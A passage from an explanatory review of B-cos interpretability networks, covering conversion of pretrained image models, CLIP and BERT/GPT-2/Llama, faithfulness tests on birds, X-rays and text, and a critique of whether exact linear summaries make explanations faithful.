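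A faithful map can lose points, for instance if a patch of yellow on another tile raised the goldfinch logit. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that scores rose when they counted only the strongest pixels. The test also favours easy images, because it uses the ones the network is most confident about. The high scores do show that, on such images, B-cos networks draw most of their positive evidence for a class from the right object, provided that their contribution maps are accurate.

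When a network gives two classes similar scores, subtracting one class's map from the other's shows which pixels favour which class. The values in the resulting map add up exactly to the difference between the two logits. Böhle and colleagues also applied the method to neurons inside a DenseNet-121 and found several that responded mainly to watermarks. Watermarks are unrelated to what a photograph depicts, but they can help a classifier if only some classes in the training data have them.

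### Converting a trained network

Training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) reuse existing weights in *B-cosification*. A conventional network is already close to a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. Their method first rewrites the trained network in that form, which leaves its outputs unchanged, and then makes the changes that require more training.

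The first layer has to accept six colour channels instead of three. Standard networks normalise each channel, subtracting its average over the training images and dividing by its spread. If the red value becomes s after this step, its inverse becomes −s. The conversion therefore gives the red channel half of its old weight w and gives the inverse channel the same number with a minus sign. The result is the same as before:

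(w/2) · s + (−w/2) · (−s) = w · s

ReLU can stay because it is a special case of MaxOut in which one of the two units has only zero weights. Transformers often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which the method treats as multiplication by a factor that depends on the input. The weight vectors keep their lengths, whereas the original B-cos transform scales them to unit length. Arya and colleagues argue that a weight vector's length makes no difference if batch normalisation follows, because the normalisation divides it out. The converted networks performed well even though some layers have no normalisation after them. Unit-length weights may still help transformers, as they gave higher final accuracy in five of the six on which the team tried both versions.

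Raising B to 2 and removing the biases do affect the outputs. Arya and colleagues compared sudden and gradual ways of making each change, mainly on a ResNet-18. With B left at 1, the retrained network scored 33.8% in the grid pointing game, compared with 68.1% at B = 1.25 and 87.4% at B = 2. Raising B gradually or letting the network learn its value made only a small difference, and shrinking the biases gradually improved localisation only slightly. They settled on the simplest procedure, setting B to 2 and all biases to zero at once and then training for up to 90 epochs.

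Removing the biases raised the ResNet-18's localisation score in the pointing game from 47.2% to 87.6%. Putting back the stored averages in batch normalisation, which act as biases, had an even larger effect, lowering the score from 86.8% to 28.8% while accuracy fell by only half a point. A ResNet-50, however, scored 92.6% with its biases and 92.7% without them. With biases, the contributions do not add up to the logit, so a high score in the pointing game does not guarantee a complete explanation.

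The next table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The last column covers standard networks that had the same extra training as the converted ones. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but v2 starts from weights that were trained for longer and with more image alterations.

| Network | Standard | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos | Standard, trained further |
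|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-50 v1 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 72.1 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| ViT-L | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 75.7 |
| ViT-Ti with stem | 72.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
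| ViT-S with stem | 75.7 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B with stem | 76.8 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| ViT-L with stem | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 77.6 |

Ten of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than the B-cos networks trained from scratch, and the average gain over all twelve was 2.5 points. Those ten also matched the accuracy of the from-scratch networks with less training, from 1.4 times faster for ViT-L to 9 times faster for several others, with an average of 5.2. The two largest transformers with a stem never matched it. These speedups count only the additional training, not the training that produced the original weights. The inherited weights clearly help, since a ResNet-50 put through the same procedure from random weights reached only 72.7%. Localisation was about as good as in B-cos networks trained from scratch, and the explanations began to look similar after a single epoch.

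Arya and colleagues report that converted networks often outperform the standard ones, and they do in five of the twelve cases. But the converted networks had trained for 90 more epochs. When the standard networks got the same extra training, the standard networks were ahead in ten cases, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Conversion therefore lowers accuracy slightly for most networks, and the tiny transformers again lose the most.

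ResNet-50 v2 lost 3.6 points of accuracy in conversion, but the standard network lost almost as much under the same retraining, so the recipe probably caused more of the loss than the B-cos changes did. The B-cos ResNet-50 that Böhle and colleagues had trained from scratch for 600 epochs reached 79.5%, higher than any converted version, though conversion took far less training.

### A converted CLIP

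The most ambitious conversion was of CLIP, an OpenAI model with an image network and a text network. The two networks turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers that can be compared. Users can sort images into classes they choose by describing each class in words and picking the description whose numbers are closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples of the classes.

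Arya and colleagues converted CLIP's image network, a ResNet-50, and left the text network unchanged. They trained the converted network to reproduce the original's output, using either ImageNet or CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images. The gap between the converted network and the original varied widely between tasks. The version trained on ImageNet images scored 59% on ImageNet, compared with 60% for the original CLIP, and both scored 71% on CIFAR-10. On flowers it scored 58% against the original's 66%, on car models 37% against 54%, and on handwritten digits 38% against 58%. Training on ImageNet images helped its ImageNet score, since the version trained on CC3M scored only 52% there.

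Arya and colleagues call the converted CLIP competitive, which is fair for everyday objects but overstated for the specialised tasks. It did much better than an alternative that needed less compute, in which they added one linear layer to an existing B-cos network and trained that layer to imitate CLIP. That version scored 52% on ImageNet but only 2% on identifying car models.

The converted model can show why an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a cow". CLIP's image network ends by combining features from different parts of the image, and maps that explain this combined output are diffuse. Arya and colleagues sharpened the maps by giving more weight to the features that best matched the phrase, raising each feature's cosine similarity with the phrase to a power p. With a high p, the maps show the object in fine detail, but they explain this reweighted match rather than the score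 CLIP uses to classify the image.

### A stricter test with artificial birds

An image made of nine unrelated tiles is unlike anything in a classifier's training data. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) mentions the B-cos grids among the tests that may have this problem. Its benchmark, built at the Technical University of Darmstadt by researchers outside the B-cos group, avoids it. The benchmark contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Software can remove a part and draw the scene again. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network is already familiar with such birds when it is tested.

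Hesse and colleagues compare explanations with the effects of real changes to the image. They remove each part in turn, record how far the logit falls, and check whether the explanation gave more importance to the parts whose removal lowered the logit more. They also keep only the parts that an explanation marks as important, to see whether the prediction stays the same, and then remove those parts to see whether it changes. Another test checks whether explanations for two classes highlight the parts specific to each.

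For B-cos networks, the removal test is stricter than the pointing game. A part's contribution is its share of the logit for the intact image. Because W(x) changes with the image, the logit may not fall by that amount when the part is removed. Hesse and colleagues also consider their measurements imperfect, because they remove one part at a time as if the network processed the parts separately, which may not be true.

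### Grid patterns on chest X-rays

B-cos explanations for ResNets often contain a visible grid. Böhle and colleagues noticed it in 2023 and attributed it to the way these networks reduce the resolution of their internal images. The grid is severe on chest X-rays, and Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues considered the standard maps unsuitable for clinical use because of it in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025). The team combined researchers from the University of Mannheim with members of the Saarbrücken group, so the paper is not an independent test of B-cos. Tran and colleagues had already published work on B-cos transformers for medical images in 2023.

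The grid comes from aliasing. A ResNet halves the resolution by keeping only every second value in each direction. Patterns too fine for the remaining values turn into coarser, false ones, which is also why a striped shirt can shimmer on television. In a B-cos network, these false patterns affect both the dot products and the cosines, so they become part of W(x) and appear in the map. The map is accurate in this respect, because the grid is part of the network's computation, but the grid makes the map harder for a doctor to read.

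Arya and colleagues therefore changed the network and kept the explanation method. They ran each of these layers at full resolution, then filtered out the finest patterns before discarding any values. For the filter, they tried BlurPool, which blurs the internal image slightly, and ASAP, which uses a Fourier transform to split the image into waves and deletes those too fine for the lower resolution.

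The tests used a public collection of X-rays in which annotators had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. The results below are percentages for ResNet-50, averaged over 15 training runs. Recall is the share of pneumonia cases that the network detects. Overlap is the area shared by the most strongly highlighted region and the boxes, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Network | Accuracy | Recall | Overlap with boxes |
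|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5 | 50.6 | not measured |
| B-cos | 80.5 | 74.8 | 4.7 |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 79.2 | 79.2 | 10.6 |
| B-cos with ASAP | 79.9 | 77.5 | 9.6 |

Both filters removed the grid and about doubled the overlap between the maps' strongest regions and the boxes, but the overlap remained low. The share of positive attribution inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to 20.1% with BlurPool and 21.1% with ASAP, so the evidence as a whole did not become more concentrated on the disease.

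The large gain in recall depends on oversampling, which balances the training data by making the rarer class appear more often. Without it, and with the same image alterations, the standard network and all three B-cos versions detected between 55% and 56% of the cases, and their accuracies were within a percentage point of one another. Oversampling evidently led the B-cos networks to detect more cases but also raise more false alarms, and it did not have this effect on the standard network.

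On a second collection, with 14 kinds of finding that can occur together, the filters hurt classification more clearly. The team measured this with mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks images that show a finding above those that do not. The ordinary B-cos ResNet-50 scored 53.5%, better than the standard network's 50.6%. Its score dropped to 47.8% with BlurPool and 47.6% with ASAP, while the overlap with the annotators' boxes rose from 2.3% to just over 5%.

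## What happens when B-cos is applied to language models?

When Wang and colleagues converted BERT, a small language model, into a B-cos network, its accuracy at classifying texts fell by about one to three percentage points. Its word scores did better than post-hoc explanations on most tests of faithfulness. Raising the exponent B too far made the model less accurate and more biased. A trial with models that write text did not show clearly how much the conversion reduces their performance.

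### Converting BERT

BERT is a transformer that reads a whole text at once. Google pre-trained it to fill in words hidden in a large amount of text. To turn it into a classifier, developers usually add a prediction head, a small network that produces a logit for each class, and then fine-tune the whole model (train it further on labelled texts). The software adds a marker at the start and end of each text, and the head takes the activations for the start marker as its input. Wang and colleagues also converted DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, and RoBERTa, which has the same basic design but more pre-training.

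The conversion adapts the method that Arya and colleagues developed for image networks. It deletes every bias, including those in the attention and normalisation layers, and replaces every linear step with a B-cos transform that starts from the old weights. It also deletes the activation function in the prediction head. In BERT this is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A dynamic linear map would have to treat tanh as multiplication by tanh(z)/z, which software cannot compute reliably when z is close to zero. The sigmoid, which some other prediction heads use, cannot be treated as multiplication at zero at all, because it equals 0.5 there and no factor multiplied by zero gives 0.5. Wang and colleagues expected the nonlinearity of the B-cos layers to make up for the missing function.

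A converted model needs further training to recover its abilities. Arya and colleagues started from image networks that could already do their task, whereas developers of text classifiers usually start from a general pre-trained model. Wang and colleagues therefore converted the general model and then trained it on the task for five epochs, so that it adapted to the B-cos layers and learned the task at the same time. They used binary cross-entropy loss, as in B-cos image networks, but lowered the exponent B from the usual 2 to 1.5 for two datasets and 1.25 for the third.

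### Attention and normalisation as linear maps

For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted sum over all the tokens in the text:

output for token i = a_i1 · V x_1 + a_i2 · V x_2 + … + a_in · V x_n

Here x_1 to x_n are the lists of numbers that represent the n tokens, and V is a matrix of learned weights. The attention weights a_i1 to a_in are positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer calculates them from the tokens themselves, using two more learned matrices to compare token i with every other token.

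Suppose the text is "not good", and the layer computes its output for "good" with an attention weight of 0.7 on "good" and 0.3 on "not". The output is 0.7 times V x_good plus 0.3 times V x_not. The explanation treats the 0.7 and 0.3 as fixed, as it does the shrinking factors in B-cos layers, so the output is a linear map of x_good and x_not. Real attention layers make several such calculations in parallel and combine the results with one more matrix, so the whole layer is still a dynamic linear map.

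Layer normalisation without biases can also be used, as it is in the B-cos image networks, because even subtracting the average of a token's numbers is a linear step. For example, subtracting the average, 2, from each number in the list (1, 3) gives (−1, 1), and so does multiplying the list by a matrix with the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the numbers it received, which gives W(x) x + x. This equals (W(x) + I) x, where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. The steps then multiply into one matrix, as in the image networks, and the score of a token is

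score of token i = w_i(X) · x_i

where x_i is now the token's embedding, X is the whole text and w_i(X) is the part of the predicted class's row that applies to this token. The embedding is a sum of numbers for the word and numbers for its position. In B-cos vision transformers, the positions contributed a part of the logit that the pixel scores left out. Wang and colleagues attribute the logit to the combined embedding, so nothing is left over, but each word's score also includes the effect of where the word stands.

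### Accuracy on three classification tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the classifiers on AG News (news items on four topics), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) and HateXplain. They reported that BERT lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy on AG News and HateXplain, and 3.06 points on IMDB, where it fell from 94.06% to 91.00%.

The loss on IMDB raises the share of reviews that the model gets wrong by about half, from 5.9% to 9.0%. The loss on HateXplain may be larger than 1 point, because two tables in the paper give 80.77% for conventional BERT and 78.64% for the B-cos version, a gap of 2.1 points.

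### Measuring faithfulness on text

Two of the three faithfulness measures rely on masking tokens. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence after masking the highest-scoring tokens, and it should be large if the prediction depends on them. Sufficiency is the fall in confidence after masking all the other tokens, and it should be small.

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a review is positive. If masking the top tenth of the tokens reduces this to 60%, comprehensiveness is 35 points. If the model is 97% confident when it sees only the top tenth, sufficiency is −2 points, because the model is more confident with less text. Wang and colleagues took both measurements for the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and combined the results into one score.

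The third measure, the sequence pointing game, adapts the grid pointing game to text and needs no masking. The researchers join two texts of different classes, such as a sports report and a technology report, in random order. Attribution spread evenly across both texts would score 50%. Like the image version, the game uses easy examples. The researchers cut each text to a fixed length and keep those that the conventional model then classifies correctly with at least 75% confidence.

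Wang and colleagues compared the B-cos explanations with those from six post-hoc methods applied to conventional BERT: LIME, attention weights, two gradient methods, Shapley value sampling, and DecompX, which tracks each token's share of the activations from layer to layer. They also applied the six methods to Saloss BERT, a model trained with an extra loss intended to make its explanations more faithful. The table compares the B-cos scores with the best score any of the six methods achieved on each model.

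| Dataset and measure | Best post-hoc, conventional BERT | Best post-hoc, Saloss BERT | B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 52.2 | 59.4 | 64.2 |
| AG News, sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| AG News, sequence pointing game (higher is better) | 84.5 | 76.2 | 87.9 |
| IMDB, comprehensiveness | 58.3 | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, sufficiency | 2.4 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
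| IMDB, sequence pointing game | 71.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| HateXplain, comprehensiveness | 44.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 |
| HateXplain, sufficiency | 2.4 | 13.2 | −4.9 |
| HateXplain, sequence pointing game | 67.2 | 72.4 | 77.6 |

B-cos BERT has the best score in eight of the nine rows. In comprehensiveness, it leads the best post-hoc method on conventional BERT by about 14 points on average. Its lead over Saloss BERT is smaller, at only 1 point on HateXplain. In the pointing game on IMDB, Shapley value sampling on conventional BERT does slightly better than B-cos.

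The B-cos version of DistilBERT had the best score on all nine measurements, though it had fewer competitors because neither DecompX nor Saloss was available for that model. With RoBERTa, B-cos came first on six of the nine. One of the three exceptions was comprehensiveness on HateXplain, where B-cos scored 51.3 and Shapley value sampling on the Saloss model scored 55.8. Across all models and datasets, B-cos explanations were ahead in 23 of 27 cases. This is a strong result, but not a uniform one, although Wang and colleagues describe B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful than post-hoc ones.

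Some other models first choose a set of important words and then base their prediction on those. Wang and colleagues tested one such BERT model, which had learned from words people had marked as important. On HateXplain, its accuracy was 80.1%, higher than that of B-cos BERT, but its comprehensiveness score was only 36.1.

### What each change contributes

The scores above depend on both the model and the explanation method, and conversion changes several parts of the model at once. To separate the effects, Wang and colleagues undid one change at a time and repeated the tests on HateXplain. In the last two rows of the table, the models are unchanged and only the explanation differs.

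| Version | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sequence pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full B-cos BERT, B = 1.5 | 78.64 | 59.66 | −4.89 | 77.57 |
| With B = 1 | 78.07 | 57.19 | −2.57 | 70.18 |
| With ordinary cross-entropy | 79.00 | 49.22 | −7.91 | 79.21 |
| With biases and tanh kept | 77.65 | 52.23 | −3.80 | 74.30 |
| B-cos BERT, explained by its gradient | 78.64 | 44.93 | −0.60 | 53.57 |
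| Conventional BERT, explained by W(x) x | 80.77 | 44.92 | 2.80 | 70.20 |

Setting B to 1 removes the alignment pressure. This lowers the pointing game score by 7.39 points but lowers comprehensiveness by only about 2.5 points. The exponent therefore matters mainly for matching evidence to the right class, and most of the lead in comprehensiveness must come from something other than the exponent.

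Much of the gain in comprehensiveness comes from the loss function. Replacing binary cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy, which makes the classes compete for a total probability of 1, lowers comprehensiveness by more than 10 points. The other three results improve slightly, so binary cross-entropy is not clearly better for explanations. Comprehensiveness measures changes in probability, and the loss function affects how the model converts evidence into probabilities. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a difference in the model's confidence and have little to do with which tokens the explanation ranks highest.

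Keeping the biases and the tanh lowers comprehensiveness by 7 points, the pointing score by 3, and accuracy by 1. Removing them therefore did not reduce the classifier's accuracy once alignment pressure was in place.

The explanation method has the largest effect on the pointing game score. In the same B-cos model, using the gradient instead of W(x) lowers the score by 24 points, to just above the 50% that evenly spread attributions would get. Unlike W(x), the gradient does not hold the cosines and attention weights fixed.

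The last row shows results for a linear summary of conventional BERT that leaves out the model's biases, the kind of explanation Wang and colleagues used as their example of a misleading one. On HateXplain it did about as well as the best post-hoc methods on that model. Its comprehensiveness was 44.92, against their best of 44.86, and it was 3 points ahead of them in the pointing game. Developers who do not want to lose two points of accuracy could use it without changing the model, although the scores it assigns would not add up to the logit.

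### More pre-training after conversion

Wang and colleagues also varied the order of conversion and training, using BERT on IMDB with B = 1.25 and averaging the results over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Sequence pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional fine-tuning | 94.06 | not measured |
| B-cos with random starting weights | 88.25 | 60.92 |
| Conversion, then 5 epochs of fine-tuning | 91.00 | 70.66 |
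| 5 epochs of fine-tuning, then conversion and 5 more | 91.27 | 70.78 |
| Conversion, 5 epochs of pre-training, then fine-tuning | 91.45 | 71.86 |
| Conversion, 20 epochs of pre-training, then fine-tuning | 92.87 | 75.01 |

Fine-tuning before conversion made almost no difference, which supports combining the two. The combined method reached its best result after about 4,300 training steps, compared with 6,700 for conventional fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues count this as faster convergence, but the B-cos model's best result was 3 points lower.

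Extra pre-training helped more. Before fine-tuning, the converted model was trained to predict hidden words in 25,000 sentences from Wikipedia. After 20 passes, it was only 1.2 points less accurate than conventional BERT, and its pointing score was higher than that of any post-hoc method on IMDB. This took about 31,000 additional steps, several times as many as fine-tuning. Much of the original loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from too little training after conversion, though the conventional model did not receive the same extra pre-training.

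### How people rated the explanations

Earlier work on B-cos had relied on automatic tests. Wang and colleagues ran the first study with people. Five annotators rated explanations for 50 texts from AG News and 50 from HateXplain. For each text, they saw the model's prediction and four coloured versions of the text in random order. One version showed the B-cos explanation, and the other three showed explanations from three of the stronger post-hoc methods applied to conventional BERT. The study included only texts for which both models made the same prediction.

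The annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how easily they could understand the model's reasoning from it, and again on how closely it matched the reasoning a person would use. B-cos explanations received the highest average ratings on both scales. The differences were statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons with B-cos (three post-hoc methods on two scales).

The rating instructions probably helped B-cos, because they reserved the top understanding score for explanations that highlighted "only the most relevant words", and alignment pressure tends to concentrate attribution on a few words. This standard is reasonable for readability, but it penalizes a complete explanation of a model that uses many words. The texts were short, with under 40 tokens for AG News and under 25 for HateXplain, so the study does not cover long documents.

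Sun distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve a goal such as making a more accurate decision. Of the two, the B-cos study measured only plausibility. It did not test whether a moderator with B-cos explanations would catch more of the classifier's mistakes.

Even with B-cos, one score per word cannot show how a word's contribution depends on its neighbours. In film reviews, the phrase "not good" as a whole usually receives a score that fits its meaning, but the score for "good" is positive in some reviews and negative in others, even when the overall sentiment is the same. Wang and colleagues report similar problems with other methods. Explanations that score pairs of words or phrases, which Sun also studies, can show how words interact. Wang and colleagues consider B-cos explanations suitable for tasks such as sentiment analysis,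 where a few words often determine the answer, and less informative for tasks that need several steps of reasoning or outside knowledge.

### The effects of a high exponent

The choice of B matters more for text than for images. The next table gives results for B-cos BERT on HateXplain, averaged over three runs.

| B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 78.6 | 79.2 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 70.4 | 73.6 |
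| Comprehensiveness | 55.1 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 35.8 | 27.1 |
| Sequence pointing game (%) | 69.8 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 77.3 |

Accuracy is highest at B = 1.25, as it was for the first B-cos image networks, but it falls much further at high B than it did in those networks. Comprehensiveness more than halves between B = 1.5 and B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sparse explanations. At high B, most tokens have scores close to zero, so their ranking is unreliable, and masking the top 30% or 40% may miss tokens that matter. The pointing game score hardly changes. This may be because it adds up attribution and does not depend on the ranking of minor tokens.

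They also used 100 texts to measure how well the weights and inputs aligned inside the model. Alignment was generally stronger at B = 1.5 than in conventional BERT or at B = 1. At B = 2.5 the best-aligned pairs were even more closely aligned, but other pairs had very low alignment, possibly because some weight vectors had specialised so much that they matched few inputs. Some layers then produced strongly negative outputs, which BERT's activation function, GELU, multiplies by a factor close to zero, so whatever passes through those neurons disappears from the explanation.

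A model that relies on fewer words can also rely on the wrong ones. On HateXplain, where about 60% of the texts are labeled "toxic", the model with B = 2.5 predicted that label much too often. It also gave more attribution to the markers at the start and end of the text, which have no meaning of their own. This bias toward the common label did not appear on AG News or IMDB, where the classes are balanced.

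Wang and colleagues then looked at the test texts that contain the word "black". The human labels classify 49.02% of these texts as toxic. The models predicted the following shares:

| Model | Texts with "black" predicted toxic (%) |
|---|---|
| Conventional BERT | 52.94 |
| B-cos, B = 1 | 59.80 |
| B-cos, B = 1.5 | 56.86 |
| B-cos, B = 2.5 | 73.53 |

The jump at B = 2.5 is large, but the smaller differences are less certain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 102 texts, and if so, conventional BERT and the B = 1.5 model differ by only four texts. Some of the increase at B = 2.5 must come from the model's tendency to predict "toxic" whether or not a text contains the word.

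One example isolates the word's effect better. A sentence complains that America is racist because people there think Asians are smarter than "blacks and hispanics". Its label is "not toxic", but all three B-cos models classified it as toxic, with a confidence of 70% at B = 1, 93% at B = 1.5 and almost 100% at B = 2.5. Replacing "blacks" with "whites" lowered the confidence that it was toxic to 54%, 9% and 7%. At B = 1.5, the setting used in the main experiments, changing one word about race therefore changed the classification. This is one sentence chosen as an illustration, and the comparison does not include conventional BERT.

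The explanations put most of the attribution on "blacks", so a developer who read them could have noticed the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest using B-cos explanations to find and reduce such biases, but they have not tested this. For practical use, they recommend setting B between 1 and 2, with smaller values for varied language, such as online forum posts, and for training data that may be biased.

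### Models that write text

BERT cannot write continuous text as chatbots do. Chatbots use decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from those before it. Wang and colleagues present their work on such models as a first exploration. They converted GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends the method to graph data, not to larger language models.

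Wang and colleagues converted GPT-2 and Llama more mildly than BERT, with B = 1.1. They left the last linear step, which turns activations into a logit for each possible token, unchanged because it shares its weights with the embeddings. They also used ordinary cross-entropy, since under the binary version the model could have reduced the loss by making these unrestricted weights ever larger. They then trained the converted models on text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, using 500,000 sentences for GPT-2 and 4 million for Llama.

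To test the explanations, the researchers used sentences in which one earlier word determines the right continuation. Nine sets of sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests. After "Katherine can't help", the model should prefer "herself" to "himself", and the name "Katherine" is the evidence. In the other test, indirect object identification, two people find something, one gives it to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For each sentence, the researchers computed an explanation of why the model preferred the right continuation to the wrong one, and ranked the earlier words by their scores. They then calculated the mean reciprocal rank of the evidence, which is 1 if the evidence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

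| Method | GPT-2, BLiMP | GPT-2, indirect object | Llama, BLiMP | Llama, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.513 | 0.236 | 0.513 | 0.233 |
| Removing one token at a time | 0.637 | 0.852 | 0.620 | 0.477 |
| ALTI Logit | 0.739 | 1.000 | not measured | not measured |
| B-cos | 0.756 | 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.991 |

ALTI Logit is a post-hoc method that traces each token's contribution through the layers. Its scores come from an earlier paper by other researchers. B-cos has or shares the highest average in every column, but its results vary widely between test sets. It came first in only two of the nine BLiMP sets on GPT-2 and four on Llama. On GPT-2, it scored 0.457 for sentences that test the use of "ever", below the 0.612 of a random ranking. The converted model gave the right word in those sentences a probability only 0.02 percentage points higher than the wrong one, so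 it may hardly have used the evidence.

The test's right answer is the word a grammarian would point to, but a model can reach the correct continuation in another way. A high score therefore shows that an explanation agrees with human reasoning, but not necessarily with the model's.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the converted models are comparable to the originals in language ability. Both still gave the right continuations higher probability, by similar or larger margins, except that GPT-2's margin in the indirect object test shrank slightly, from 33.5 to 32.7 percentage points. The evidence on general text is harder to interpret. It consists of perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so that a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The reported values are 3.10 for GPT-2 and 3.04 for its B-cos version, and 2.51 for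 Llama and 2.64 for its B-cos version.

These numbers from Wang and colleagues are far too low to be perplexities. They are almost certainly losses, which are the natural logarithms of perplexities. For comparison, *reproducing gpt2*, a guide to the training software nanoGPT, lists a loss of 3.12 for the original GPT-2 small on OpenWebText. If the reported values are losses, conversion raised Llama's perplexity by 14%, from about 12.3 to 14.0, an increase that is easy to overlook when the values are given as 2.51 and 2.64. GPT-2's perplexity fell by 6%, from about 22.2 to 20.9.

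GPT-2's apparent improvement probably comes from the extra training. The unconverted model's value is almost the same as the guide's figure for GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, so the unconverted model evidently had no further training on OpenWebText. According to the guide, ordinary GPT-2 reaches a loss of about 2.85, or a perplexity of 17.3, after fine-tuning on this collection. The B-cos version's perplexity is about 21% higher, though the comparison is rough because the test texts and the amount of training probably differ. For Llama, too, the paper describes extra training only for the converted model, so the 14% increase may understate the effect of conversion.

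## Does an exact linear summary make an explanation faithful?

For any input x, the output of a B-cos network without biases equals W(x) times x, so the input numbers' scores sum exactly to the logit. On this basis, Böhle and colleagues write that W(x) "faithfully summarises" the network's computation, and Wang and colleagues make the same claim for language models. The equation is correct, but it determines only the total of the scores, and only for one input at a time.

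ReLU networks also have exact summaries if the biases are included, although Böhle and colleagues note that people generally cannot read these summaries and that they do poorly in tests. A ReLU summary is stronger than a B-cos summary in one respect, because the same matrix and bias contributions usually fit every input in a small region around x and so also predict the effect of small changes. In a B-cos network with B above 1, no single matrix fits a whole region, because the cosines shift with almost any change to the input.

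### Many linear maps give the same output

A single neuron is enough to show how little the equation settles. In the earlier example with three neurons, the one with the weight vector (1, 0) turned the input (3, 4) into 1.8, with B = 2 and a cosine of 0.6. The B-cos explanation uses the row (0.6, 0), which gives the first number a contribution of 1.8 and the second a contribution of 0. But the row (0.2, 0.3) produces the same output:

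0.2 · 3 + 0.3 · 4 = 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8

According to this row, the second number contributed twice as much as the first. But any row (a, b) with 3a + 4b = 1.8 would give the same output. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels with six channels, a row has 301,056 entries, and the equation still sets only one condition on them.

The natural reply is that somebody chose (0.2, 0.3) to fit the answer, whereas (0.6, 0) comes from the network. The neuron multiplies the input by its weights and then by the shrinking factor, and W(x) follows these steps. Since the second weight is 0, the 4 adds nothing to the dot product. This is a good reason to prefer (0.6, 0), but it relies on more than exactness, because the neuron's formula also yields other exact rows. With B = 2 and a positive cosine, the output is ‖x‖ · cos². The length ‖x‖ is itself a dot product, between x and the unit vector in its own direction,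 which here is (0.6, 0.8). The output is therefore also

0.36 · (0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4) = 0.648 + 1.152 = 1.8

This version would be useless as an explanation because its row always points in the input's direction, so a picture of it would look like the original photograph whatever the network had learned. A defender of W(x) can reject it for that reason, but that argument relies on the principle that an explanation should reflect the weights.

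Two familiar post-hoc methods also give scores that add up to 1.8. The table compares all four. The Shapley calculation uses zero in place of a missing number.

| Explanation | Score of the first number | Score of the second number |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos, from W(x) | 1.80 | 0 |
| Row in the direction of the input | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 |
| Shapley values | 2.40 | −0.60 |

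The methods disagree about whether the second number, 4, raised the output, lowered it or had no effect. The 4 doesn't contribute to the dot product, but it makes the input longer, which lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.6. W(x) treats the cosine as fixed, while the gradient and the Shapley values include the 4's effect on it. W(x) is the map the neuron applies, but only after the input has determined the shrinking factor.

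### A contribution is not the effect of removal

Changing the second number to 0 makes the input (3, 0), which points in the same direction as the weight vector, so the cosine rises to 1. The output rises by two thirds, from 1.8 to 3, even though the second number's contribution was 0. That contribution described how the neuron produced the output of 1.8, but did not show what the neuron would do with a different input.

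Many users will want the second kind of information. A doctor who sees that a hospital's watermark has a score of 0 will probably conclude that the diagnosis would be the same without it.

The reply from the B-cos side is that training aligns the weights with the input, which narrows the gap. The same neuron with the weight vector (0.6, 0.8) is perfectly aligned with (3, 4) and outputs 5:

| Input number | Contribution | Fall in output when set to 0 |
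|---|---|---|
| First (3) | 1.80 | 2.44 |
| Second (4) | 3.20 | 3.92 |

The contributions now have the right signs and the right order, although both are too small. For very small changes the match is exact, because the cosine is at its maximum of 1, where a slight change of input barely affects it. The cosine can therefore be treated as a constant, and the gradient equals the row of W(x).

Real networks are not perfectly aligned. On B-cos BERT, the gradient did far worse than W(x) in the sequence pointing game, which could not happen if the two nearly agreed. Some of the difference comes from attention and normalisation, which the gradient also lets vary.

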